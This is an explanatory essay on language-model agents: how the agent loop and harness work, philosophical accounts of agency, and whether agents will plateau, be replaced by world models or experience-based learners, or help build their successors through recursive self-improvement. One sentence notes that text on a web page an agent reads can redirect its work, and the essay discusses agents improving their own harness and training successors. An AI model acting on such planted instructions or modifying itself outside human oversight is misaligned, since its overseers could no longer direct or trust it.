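# Whether language-model agents are an early form of AI agency that could plateau or self-improve

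## What is a language-model agent, and what would plateau or self-improvement mean?

A language-model agent is an AI system in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, working towards a goal that a person has set. Programmers use agents to find and fix software bugs, and businesses use them to search the web, fill in forms and do routine office work. The companies that build the underlying models also use agents to write their own code, which has made the old theoretical question of whether AI can improve itself a practical one. Agents may be an early stage of something more capable, their progress may level off, and they may come to design their successors. People who disagree about these possibilities often mean different things by "early", "plateau" and "self-improvement".

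### From language model to agent

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is usually a word or part of a word, which the software represents as a whole number. To produce an answer, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process inference. The function's output for a given text depends on the numbers inside the model, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights.

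Training sets the weights in stages, and *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, they seek the weights θ that maximize the sum of log p(next token | preceding tokens; θ) over the whole text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, a scorer rates the model's own attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. The scorer may be a second model that predicts human preferences or, for programming tasks, a set of tests that the code passes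 or fails.

Ordinary use doesn't change a language model's weights. A user can put a few examples into a prompt and the model will often continue the pattern, but Plaat and colleagues point out that this "in-context learning" leaves the weights unchanged.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone calls it once. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold. It holds the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the memory and the rule for stopping. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also distinguishes agents from workflows in its guide *Building effective agents*. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the steps in advance, such as one call to the model to write an advertisement and a second to translate it. In an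 agent, the model's output determines the next step.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It catalogues 30 widely used agents and includes only systems that do most of a task without continuous input from the user, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of their own, have write access to a computer, and can handle new and loosely worded tasks. Nearly all 30 run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so agents on the market differ mostly in their harnesses. The index also cautions that verbs such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intentions.

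### One run of the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for programmers, gives the example of a user who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds part of a program, and the tests are short programs that check whether that part works correctly. The harness combines the request with its standing instructions and list of tools, then sends the full text to the model.

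The model's first output is a request to run the tests. Since a model can only produce text, the harness runs the command, appends the result (three failures) to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. The model then asks to read auth.ts and the test file, and the harness appends the contents of both. Next, the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and a request to run the tests again, and all three pass. The model's last output is a sentence telling the user that the fix works. The loop ends because this output contains no tool request.

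Nobody listed these steps beforehand. Each followed from the results already in the text, so a different test failure would have led to a different file. The user keeps some control through the harness, which can ask for permission before a command runs or limit the number of tool-using turns. A limit of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

All the information about the job is in that growing text, which limits long tasks. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens that one call can contain, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that when the text passes a threshold, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, replaces the history with a shorter stand-in and continues. Mistakes also accumulate, because a wrong conclusion at one step stays in the text and can mislead later steps. Programming suits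 agents better than most work because automated tests check the results from outside the model at every turn.

Changing the harness can change what an agent achieves, even when the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's engineers built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. Once the agent had moved out of the main folder, the model made errors with relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the errors stopped. A claim about how capable an agent is therefore applies to the model and harness together.

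### From AutoGPT to the agents of 2026

The first autonomous wrappers to reach a wide public appeared in the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March, took a goal from the user, called OpenAI's GPT-4 to split it into smaller tasks and worked through them with tools such as web search. It became very popular but was not very reliable, because it often repeated a subtask endlessly and its errors compounded as it relied on its own feedback. OpenAI then gave developers a standard way for models to call functions, and in late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools. OpenAI launched Operator, which worked through a web browser, in January 2025 and its Codex command-line tool in April. In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) called Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code a "genuine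 step change" for programming because they could run the code they wrote and correct its errors. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 first appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. Staufer and colleagues also count more than twice as many papers on AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined, and they name OpenClaw, a 2026 agent, among the systems that have since raised public attention and concern to a new high.

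### Three readings of "early form"

Calling language-model agents an "early form" of AI agency could mean that they are an immature version of a design that will last. The history from AutoGPT to Claude Code fits this reading. Both use the same basic loop, but the models got better at planning and using tools, and the harnesses around them improved. On this reading, capable future agents will still be language models in a loop, with better weights, better memory and fewer errors.

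Calling agents "early" may instead mean that they are a step towards a different design. A later system might keep changing its weights while it works, or might learn mainly from acting and less from text. Today's agents could contribute to such a system. Plaat and colleagues observe that agents produce new data whenever they interact with the world, and that developers can train on this data if people or automatic checks filter it. They cite robot models whose weights developers already update using sequences of action and feedback.

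The phrase can also mean that language-model agents will do the research and engineering that produces their own successor, whatever its design. Chen and colleagues adopt a scale from Anthropic that ends at this point. It starts with people writing all the code, then moves to chatbots that help with code, agents that write it, agents that delegate to other agents, and finally agents that design and train the next model.

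These readings are compatible because they answer different questions: how far the present design can go, what comes after it, and who does the work. All three could be true. For example, developers might improve the present loop for some years, until agents become good enough at research to find an architecture that no longer resembles a language model. It is also possible that only some of the readings are true. Human researchers might invent the different design with little help from agents, or agents might train a successor that works exactly as they do. The distinction matters most if progress on the present design stalls. A stall would count heavily against the idea that the design only needs to mature, but the builder reading could still be true if agents had become competent researchers before the stall.

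### Plateau, slowdown and saturation

Agent capability reaches a plateau when its rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there. Suppose a good index of agent capability has been rising by 15 points a year. A lasting drop to 7 points a year would be a slowdown. Progress would reach a plateau if the index then moved by a point or less each year, while developers still spent heavily on raising it. One flat quarter wouldn't establish either, because new models arrive at irregular intervals and observers need time to confirm that a change is lasting.

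A benchmark is saturated when agents reach the highest score it allows, which can happen while their capability is still rising. If a benchmark has 100 software faults, and three have defective tests that reject every correct repair, the highest possible score is 97. An agent that repairs the other 97 faults and a far better agent will get the same score, even if a harder test would show the difference. To tell saturation from a plateau in capability, evaluators have to give the same agents harder tasks and check whether the unsolved tasks can be passed.

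Whether progress appears to slow down can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If the longest task that agents can complete grows from one hour to two, three and four hours in successive years, progress is steady in hours but slows when measured in doublings, because each gain is a smaller percentage than the one before. A plateau is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since a quantity that has stopped growing looks flat on both.

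Claims about plateaus also need to specify what is plateauing. Plaat and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the performance of training was "reportedly plateauing" because developers found it harder to enlarge and improve their datasets. This concerns only one source of progress, and agents could keep improving through reinforcement learning or better harnesses even if larger text datasets stopped helping. Plaat and colleagues also propose using data from agents to address the shortage.

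### Self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Self-improvement here means a change that an AI system makes to its own harness, training data or weights and that later runs inherit. Many researchers use the word more broadly. Chen and colleagues include systems that improve only their own outputs, but they also rank methods by how long the gain lasts. A revised answer lasts only for the episode that produced it, some weight updates last for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

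Getting a better answer by thinking longer does not count as self-improvement. Claude's agent software has an "effort" setting, which controls how much reasoning the model produces before it acts. Suppose a user runs the repair of auth.ts at low effort and one test still fails. At maximum effort, the model works through more possible causes, finds the right one, and all the tests pass. But when another user opens a new session the next day, the weights and the harness are unchanged, and the extra reasoning is gone. The corrected auth.ts remains, but it is part of the user's program rather than the agent.

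Engineers fixed the faulty file paths in the SWE-bench agent by rewriting a tool, and every later run benefited. If the agent had traced its errors to the tool and rewritten the definition itself, that would have been modest self-improvement. The steps would have been much like those in the repair of auth.ts (reading a file, editing it and running the tests), but the edit would count as self-improvement because the file was part of the agent.

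Recursive self-improvement also requires that the change make the system better at producing the next change. Whether a change meets this requirement is a matter of degree, since a tool that handles file paths correctly helps with all programming, including work on the harness. A clearer case would be an agent that improved its own method for finding and testing changes to itself. Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard for the open-ended form, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement and no fixed external measure constrains it. By that standard, nearly everything in their survey is bounded refinement.

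The idea is much older than language models. The British mathematician Irving John Good had sketched it by 1959, and his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, gave it the form that people still cite. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

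The first part of Good's argument is close to true by definition, but the conclusion needs the further premise that the difficulty of designing better machines does not grow faster than the designers' ability. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later started from Good's paragraph to study what a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) examined limits on computation that could restrict this process. Alignment Forum's *Recursive self improvement*, an entry in an online reference work, states that a system able to improve its own ability to improve will gain exponentially more at each step, which does not follow from the premises. Such a system could also gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and if the gains kept halving, they would never total more than 20. Recursive self-improvement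 can therefore end in a plateau, and it accelerates only if a further condition holds.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds every human. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention, and that may begin with very little intelligence. Language-model agents fit this definition badly. Their harness is ordinary code and text, which an agent can edit as it edited auth.ts, but most of their ability lies in the weights, and no one can improve hundreds of billions of numbers by reading through them and correcting a few. The Alignment Forum entry accordingly describes neural networks, the class that includes language models, as likely to have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. An agent can still contribute indirectly, by writing the software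 that trains a model or by producing and selecting the data, and a training run then sets new weights. The result may be a separate, more capable successor, while the agent that helped to make it stays unchanged.

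## Do today's agents have agency, or only parts of it?

Whether a language-model agent literally chooses actions and pursues goals depends on what agency requires. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, show that engineers and philosophers disagree widely about this. In their textbook, the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including worms, thermostats and countries. Many philosophers require far more. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson argued around 1960 that an action differs from a mere movement because an intention lies behind it, and that intentions involve beliefs and desires.

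Symons and Abumusab call this a threshold account, because a system that fails any one of the conditions does not count as an agent. They prefer to treat agency as a collection of capacities that a system can have separately and to different degrees. Another textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives most of a workable list of these capacities: operating autonomously, persisting over time, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals. Philosophers who start from biology add self-maintenance.

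### Beliefs and desires

Requiring an agent to have beliefs and desires does not by itself exclude machines. Some philosophers hold that agency also requires consciousness, which would rule out today's agents unless they are conscious. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) sets a less demanding standard. It uses Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. If such explanations work well, List takes this as a reason to regard the system as an intentional agent, whatever it is made of; human beings, too, are made of cells that have no beliefs.

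The repair of auth.ts is easy to explain this way. The agent opened the file because its goal was to fix the tests and the results pointed to it. An explanation in terms of billions of weights might be more exact, but nobody could use it.

The attribution is less certain than it looks, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with a dog near unattended food. We can assume the dog wants the food, so we can infer its beliefs from its movements. Researchers still dispute which drives, if any, a language model has, so an observer must guess both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour. The goal in the auth.ts example may have been a working program, passing tests or an answer the user would approve of, and we would expect the same commands from all three. Tool use helps a little, because an agent's log shows whether it ran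 the tests it claims to have run, whereas in pure conversation a model's statements are its only behaviour.

Plaat and colleagues cite a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, whether or not it has beliefs. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. If a programming agent's edits made more tests fail, it would receive the results and could try something else.

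### Degrees or a threshold?

Symons and Abumusab treat agency as a matter of degree mainly for a practical reason. If a Tesla on autopilot crashes, an investigator has to know which decisions the software made in order to divide the blame between driver and developer. A theory on which software cannot decide anything makes this harder. The car's agency also varies with its surroundings. It may drive competently on a motorway but fail in a narrow street in Lisbon, where pedestrians may expect cars to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass.

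Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, accept that adult human beings are the wrong standard but defend a different threshold. They argue that it matters whether a system is a machine or an agent, because people rely on machines but trust agents like themselves and give them responsibilities. On their account, an agent's actions and goals must depend on, and in turn affect, its accessible history (what this individual has learned and done), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment. The agent does not have to be alive or conscious, but it must develop new goals while pursuing its original ones, as a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may go on to try other objects.

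Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this model to Coscientist, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 plans chemistry experiments and runs them on laboratory equipment. Coscientist had four fixed modules, and its memory reset after each experiment, so they judge it more like a tool than an agent. They also consider Smallville, a simulated town where a language model controlled each character. Each character kept a growing record of events, drew general conclusions from it and made daily plans. When one organized a Valentine's party, others changed their plans after being invited. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation.

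Both of Coscientist's shortcomings come from the design of its harness. A 2026 agent that keeps notes between jobs and can write its own tools has a history and a growing repertoire. It comes close to this threshold and may pass it, depending on whether its subgoals count as new goals.

The implications for trust are less clear. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count cats as agents, and people who live with cats take precautions based on how the cats behave. The need for safeguards likewise depends on what a system is likely to do, which we can judge better from a description of its degree of agency than from a verdict of "agent" or "not an agent".

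### Persistence and identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025) would not consider notes enough. In *Position*, they argue that language-model agents struggle with conditions more basic than having goals. Before an observer can say that an agent is keeping to its plan, the observer must be able to distinguish the agent from its surroundings and recognize it as the same agent later, both within a run and in a new one. The agent's description and actions must also be reasonably free of contradiction.

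Perrier and Bennett trace the trouble to four properties of language models, which they call pathologies. A model is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of one call for the next. It is stochastic, because the software samples its tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different behaviour. It is sensitive to wording, so a small change in the prompt can shift its goals or plans. Finally, it receives everything as tokens, so instructions, memories and descriptions of the world all arrive through the same channel. Perrier and Bennett argue that a harness can reduce these problems but not remove them. A memory store only adds text to the next call, and the model can still contradict that text.

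An agent working on a large program for four days might write its decisions to a file, reread the file whenever its context fills up, and give parts of the job to five other agents that run on the same model. The model remains stateless throughout. But the agent consists of the model and the harness together, and the file, the half-edited program and the command log form a state that shapes what happens next. The model's statelessness therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks continuity, although it does make that continuity depend on the quality of the notes. If a summary omits the reason for a decision made on day one, the agent may reverse that decision on day three.

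Random sampling matters less than it first appears, at least in programming, because two runs can find different repairs that both pass the tests. Sensitivity to wording is still a weakness, especially in long runs, because the agent reads more text and any web page it reads could contain an instruction that redirects its work.

The five helpers make identity harder to settle, because if they share a model and most of their notes, it's unclear whether there are six agents or one. Perrier and Bennett reject the comparison with ordinary human inconsistency, because a person remains the same person however anyone describes them. But they accept that legal practice gives corporations a stable identity, even though corporations have no bodies. Separate logs, permissions and roles could give agents in a group a stable identity in a similar way.

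Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the practical importance of all this is largely an empirical question. Perrier and Bennett's *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) proposes ways to measure it. Continuity is the share of questions about earlier steps that the agent answers correctly. If the first prompt assigns it the ID 2934, for instance, it should still produce that number at the fourth step. Recovery measures how far corrections undo the effect of a misleading prompt. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

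R = max(0, 1 − d(corrected, original) / d(drifted, original)),

where d is the distance between two states of the agent, such as two descriptions of itself. An agent that drifts by 0.4 and returns to within 0.1 of its original state scores 0.75.

Their persistence score is less useful. It is based on the change between successive sessions divided by the largest difference between any two sessions. With only two sessions, these amounts are equal, so even a slight change gives a score close to zero.

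In the first experiments, simulated agents conversed with a second model and repeatedly described themselves, and their descriptions drifted away from the initial prompt. This is evidence about personas in conversation, and a programming agent could describe itself differently on day four while still repairing the same program.

### Self-maintenance and goals of its own

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) requires more of an agent than a stable identity. Its standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar, which meets three conditions. The bacterium's metabolism continually rebuilds it, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings (individuality). This process makes sugar good for the bacterium, because sugar keeps it going, and poison bad, because poison damages it (normativity). By swimming towards the sugar, the bacterium regulates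 its contact with the environment according to those needs (interactional asymmetry).

They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two and meets the third only in part. People build and maintain it and set its training objective, and its survival does not depend on what it does. It responds only when prompted, although they accept that the additions that turn a model into an agent shift some of the initiative to the system. Their conclusion depends on their theory of what a mind is, and they concede that language models can comfortably count as agents for anyone who treats the mind as information processing.

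Symons and Abumusab use the same three conditions, which Barandiaran and others set out in 2009, and find that chatbots are minimal social agents. They disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros about what the conditions mean, not about how chatbots work. For Symons and Abumusab, a chatbot is an individual because a conversation has distinguishable participants, and it follows norms because developers gave it rules (a chatbot called Sparrow had 23). Factory robots could also qualify under this weaker reading. Barandiaran and Almendros require an individual that produces or at least sustains itself, and norms that arise from its own need to survive, which excludes any program that depends on people to keep it running, however capable it is.

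This objection still applies to an agent that runs for four days. The agent can restart a crashed process or shorten its own context, but this keeps the task going. The company still supplies the computers and electricity the agent needs.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. The comparison suggests that external notes can be a real part of agency. But Leonard had his own purposes before he wrote any notes, while an agent's notes start from someone else's request. On the second day of a coding task, an agent may decide, unasked, to speed up the tests before continuing, and pass that job to a helper. This new goal still serves the user's goal and normally ends with it.

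The table takes the dimensions separately for an agent with notes, tools and helpers.

| Dimension | What current agents have | What the harness supplies | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Choice of the next step from earlier results | The loop, tools and permissions | A start that needs no outside request or trigger |
| Goal-directedness | Plans and corrections that serve a stated goal | Standing instructions and access to tests | Goals that misleading text cannot redirect |
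| Persistence | Use of earlier decisions that remain in the context | Notes, summaries and saved files | A lasting record of the work inside the model |
| Identity | A recognizable role during a run | Separate logs, names and permissions | A clear boundary between agents that share a model and notes |
| Learning | Use of new examples and results in the context | Notes and tools that later runs can inherit | Changes to the weights during ordinary use |
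| Goal-setting | Subsidiary goals | Task lists and ways to delegate | Goals that do not derive from a request |
| Self-maintenance | Recovery from some failed steps | Restarts and shortened histories | Upkeep of the system by itself, for its own survival |

### What kind of early agency?

By these concepts, current agents have early agency in a modest sense. They have limited forms of several capacities that make up agency, and the harness provides many of them. Better models and harnesses could extend their autonomy, goal-directedness and persistence, so today's agents could be an immature version of a lasting design. Learning is disputed, since notes may not be an adequate substitute for changing the weights. Becoming better at programming would not make an agent sustain itself, so if self-maintenance is essential to agency, any full agency would probably come from a different kind of system.

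Agents without full agency could still help build their successors. Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions, which an agent performs for its own purposes, from operations, which a mechanism carries out, and they use "task" for work that either can do. Much research consists of such tasks. When a user asked Coscientist for a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining carbon compounds, it could look up suitable conditions, write a program to calculate the quantities, read the instructions for a heater-shaker and run the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe self-driving laboratories, which form hypotheses, test them with robots and use the results to form new ones. They consider these laboratories autonomous in the sense of being self-driven, but don't think that is enough for agency.

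Many AI experiments don't require an agent to have a robot, maintain itself or have a purpose of its own. The agent changes a line in a training program, runs it and keeps the change if the score rises. A person can set the goal of training a better model, and a company can keep the computers running. Poor persistence would be a much greater handicap, because if the agent's notes don't record which of forty experiments failed, it may run them all again.

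## Will language-model agents be replaced by a different kind of AI?

Several prominent researchers expect a different design to overtake language-model agents, and some have raised large sums to build it. They point to different weaknesses in language models. The models learn about the physical world mainly from text, they imitate what people have already written, and their weights stop changing when training ends. Even if one of these weaknesses proves fatal to the design, language-model agents could still help find their replacement.

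### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. A world model predicts what will happen after an action. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said these predictions let a system plan by comparing the results of several actions before it takes one. He thinks a world model has to learn from images, video, audio and other sensor data rather than from large amounts of text.

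Video is full of detail that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), doesn't try to predict it. An encoder E turns each observation x into a list of numbers that describes the scene, and a predictor P estimates the next description from the current one and an action a:

ŝₜ₊₁ = P(E(xₜ), aₜ)

Training reduces the distance between this estimate and E(xₜ₊₁), the description of what actually happened next. The encoder could make the distance zero by describing every scene identically, so training also has to keep the descriptions different. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through P and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot could use this to predict that pushing a glass further would tip it off the table, without trying it.

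In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again argued that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that understand and act in the physical world, not from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). In July, he had called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). He thinks this is why no car can yet drive itself everywhere and no robot can do the housework.

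The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun acknowledging that language models are becoming really good at generating code and will probably find many more uses. But he predicts that this progress will not lead to human-level intelligence.

One reply is that developers no longer train these models on text alone. Many models now take in images and sound, and the robot models that Plaat and colleagues describe learn from sequences of action and feedback. No one has yet shown that world models do better. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described current world models as brittle, and LeCun had set no date for AMI's first release when he raised the company's $1.03 billion.

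A world model might also become one component of a language-model agent. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* describes how a model at a company called Induction Labs explored a computer terminal (a window for typing commands) without human demonstrations. The company used the resulting records to train a simulator of the terminal, which it says beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for this task. A coding agent could use such a simulator to predict what a risky command would do before running it.

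For self-improvement, LeCun's concession about code matters more than his doubts about robots, because AI research is mostly programming. Language-model agents might be able to build a system that can do physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, even if they never learn to do those tasks themselves.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also contains only what people already know. Silver and Sutton conclude that further progress needs data that improves as the agent does, and they think the agent can produce it by acting and observing the results.

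Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language, so software can check every step. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to measure an action's consequences, and they call such rewards grounded. A model trained on scores from an expert who only reads cake recipes cannot discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if the scores come from people who have eaten the cake. A single fixed measure could lead an agent to act against what its user wants, so they propose a second level of learning that adjusts the reward itself. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep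 and daily steps, and the user's satisfaction would gradually change how these are combined.

They predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and eventually dwarf human data in scale. They also expect agents to learn continuously over months or years and to develop ways of reasoning more efficient than human language.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that language-model developers had already begun moving in this direction. They cite reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and coding models that learn from running their own programs, and they consider existing technology a sufficient foundation for the rest. They even count adaptation within the context, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, as a possible form of reinforcement learning. Their 2025 argument is therefore mostly about training data, and an agent built on a language model could do much of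 what they propose.

Silver has since taken a stronger position. His start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to use no human data. Its investors Huang and Lin describe the approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation". Fortune (2026) reports that colleagues often regarded him as one of the most dogmatic believers in reinforcement learning, because he argued that nothing else could take AI beyond human knowledge. According to The Decoder, some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think that language models can achieve a great deal. There is little public evidence for Silver's plan. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes a company with $1.1 billion in seed funding and several experienced new leaders, but no results.

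A small experiment gives the idea some support. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes two models that researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford trained from scratch. One wrote short programs that produced sequences of symbols, and the other learned to predict the next symbol. The first received feedback on how much its sequences helped the second learn. With more computation, the second model became better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, none of which it had seen in training.

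So a model can acquire some general skill at prediction without human data. But the researchers used small models, and they stress that a model cannot learn facts about the world this way. They also found that this training helped a model learn faster from real data afterwards, which suggests it could be an extra stage before ordinary pretraining as much as a substitute for it.

Current agents can learn from experience through reinforcement learning, but people still supply much of the structure. IBTimes UK points out that researchers design the environments, define the tasks and write the verifiers, and may have to start again for each new ability.

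### Learning on the job

New employees are often of little use for the first few months and become valuable by learning from their mistakes. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in his June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* that language models can't learn this way. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He imagined a saxophone course in which each student leaves after the first mistake and the next has to play from written notes about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play well this way, however good the notes were.

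Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person does. In an interview with Patel that October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly complained that users cannot simply tell an agent something and expect it to remember. He thought that fixing this and the other faults of agents would take about a decade.

Developers could update a model's weights after every job. The standard update is

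θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the error on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in L refers to earlier examples, although the same weights store what the model learned from them. A model that learns one company's code this way may get worse at another's, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton thinks this forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he points to the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps replacing a few little-used units in a network with new ones. The published tests of the algorithm were on a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so they don't show that the algorithm would stop a large language model from forgetting. Sutton estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. His new company,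 Oak Lab, aims to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Sutton argues that agents must learn constantly because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation of it needs continual correction. His view differs somewhat from that of his former co-author, Silver. Sutton calls training on synthetic data a big mistake, whereas Huang and Lin describe Silver's agent as learning in a world built to teach it.

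Memory and fine-tuning already approximate some of what Patel wants. An agent that has spent three months on one company's software can keep a file of which tests fail at random and which customers depend on an old feature. The developer can also fine-tune the model every month on its successful runs, mixed with older data to limit forgetting. Notes work well for facts and procedures, but probably less well for skills that an expert cannot put into words, which is the point of the saxophone example.

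An evaluator could test how much the lack of constant weight updates matters by giving an agent a hundred jobs in an unfamiliar program and comparing its improvement from the first ten to the last ten with that of a newly hired engineer. If the agent improved about as much using notes and monthly fine-tuning, the lack of constant updates would matter little. If it were still making beginner's mistakes on the hundredth job, Patel would have a strong case.

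### A brain-like design

Steven Byrnes studies how future AI might resemble the brain. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, he notes that people invented language, farming and science with no one to copy, and infers that the brain has a learning algorithm that can master new fields from scratch. He doubts that language models have an equivalent, since they get most of their ability by imitating people.

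Byrnes expects researchers to discover such an algorithm eventually. In his account of the brain, the cortex learns a model of the world, while older regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem supply built-in rewards. He predicts that an AI designed this way would need far less computing power than current models and could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

The brain is evidence that a learning algorithm of this kind can exist, but not that language models will stall without one. The forecast is also hard to check in advance, because if the change would be as abrupt as Byrnes thinks, the lack of visible progress today is little evidence against it. The clearest confirmation would be a system that learned to do original research from little human text and on modest hardware.

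Byrnes has also identified a weakness that researchers can test now. Language models are poor at what he calls "discernment", the ability to tell one's better ideas from one's worse ones (cited in Herd, 2025, *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*). Herd replies that people's first thoughts are not much better, but that people compensate by checking their ideas slowly and deliberately. He expects harnesses and training to teach agents similar habits. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes a similar view of models' remaining faults, including confusion and invented facts. It argues that the length of the tasks agents can handle is growing exponentially and that harder-to-measure qualities seem to be improving about as fast, though it admits that the second judgement is subjective.

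### How the predictions have fared

In *A Bear Case*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) expected language models to become useful tools but thought that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI. He argued that they solve problems close to those in their training data and fail on others that a person would find just as easy. He also thought that users overrate the models because the users themselves pick the good ideas out of the output.

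Ruthenis also took the need for elaborate harnesses as evidence that the models lacked real autonomy. He reasoned that even a rudimentary form of it would have shown up in the simplest AutoGPT setup in early 2023. This inference has held up poorly, since AutoGPT's basic loop became useful once better models ran in it.

| Prediction | Made in | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no model trained only on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | January 2022 | Wrong |
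| Ruthenis: GPT-5 and GPT-6 will each bring smaller gains | March 2025 | Wrong on a broad index of benchmarks |
| Ruthenis: models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | March 2025 | Right about the result, late by about nine months |
| Ruthenis: agents will lose their way in long, complex work | March 2025 | Wrong on standard tests, open for messier work |
| Ruthenis: reinforcement learning will not help much where answers are hard to check | March 2025 | Open |
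| Silver and Sutton: experience will dwarf human data | April 2025 | Under way, open |
| LeCun: language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | Repeated in 2026 | Stands so far, with no deadline |
| Patel: even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | June 2025 | Not yet due |
| Ruthenis: a different approach will appear, probably in the 2030s | March 2025 | Not yet due |

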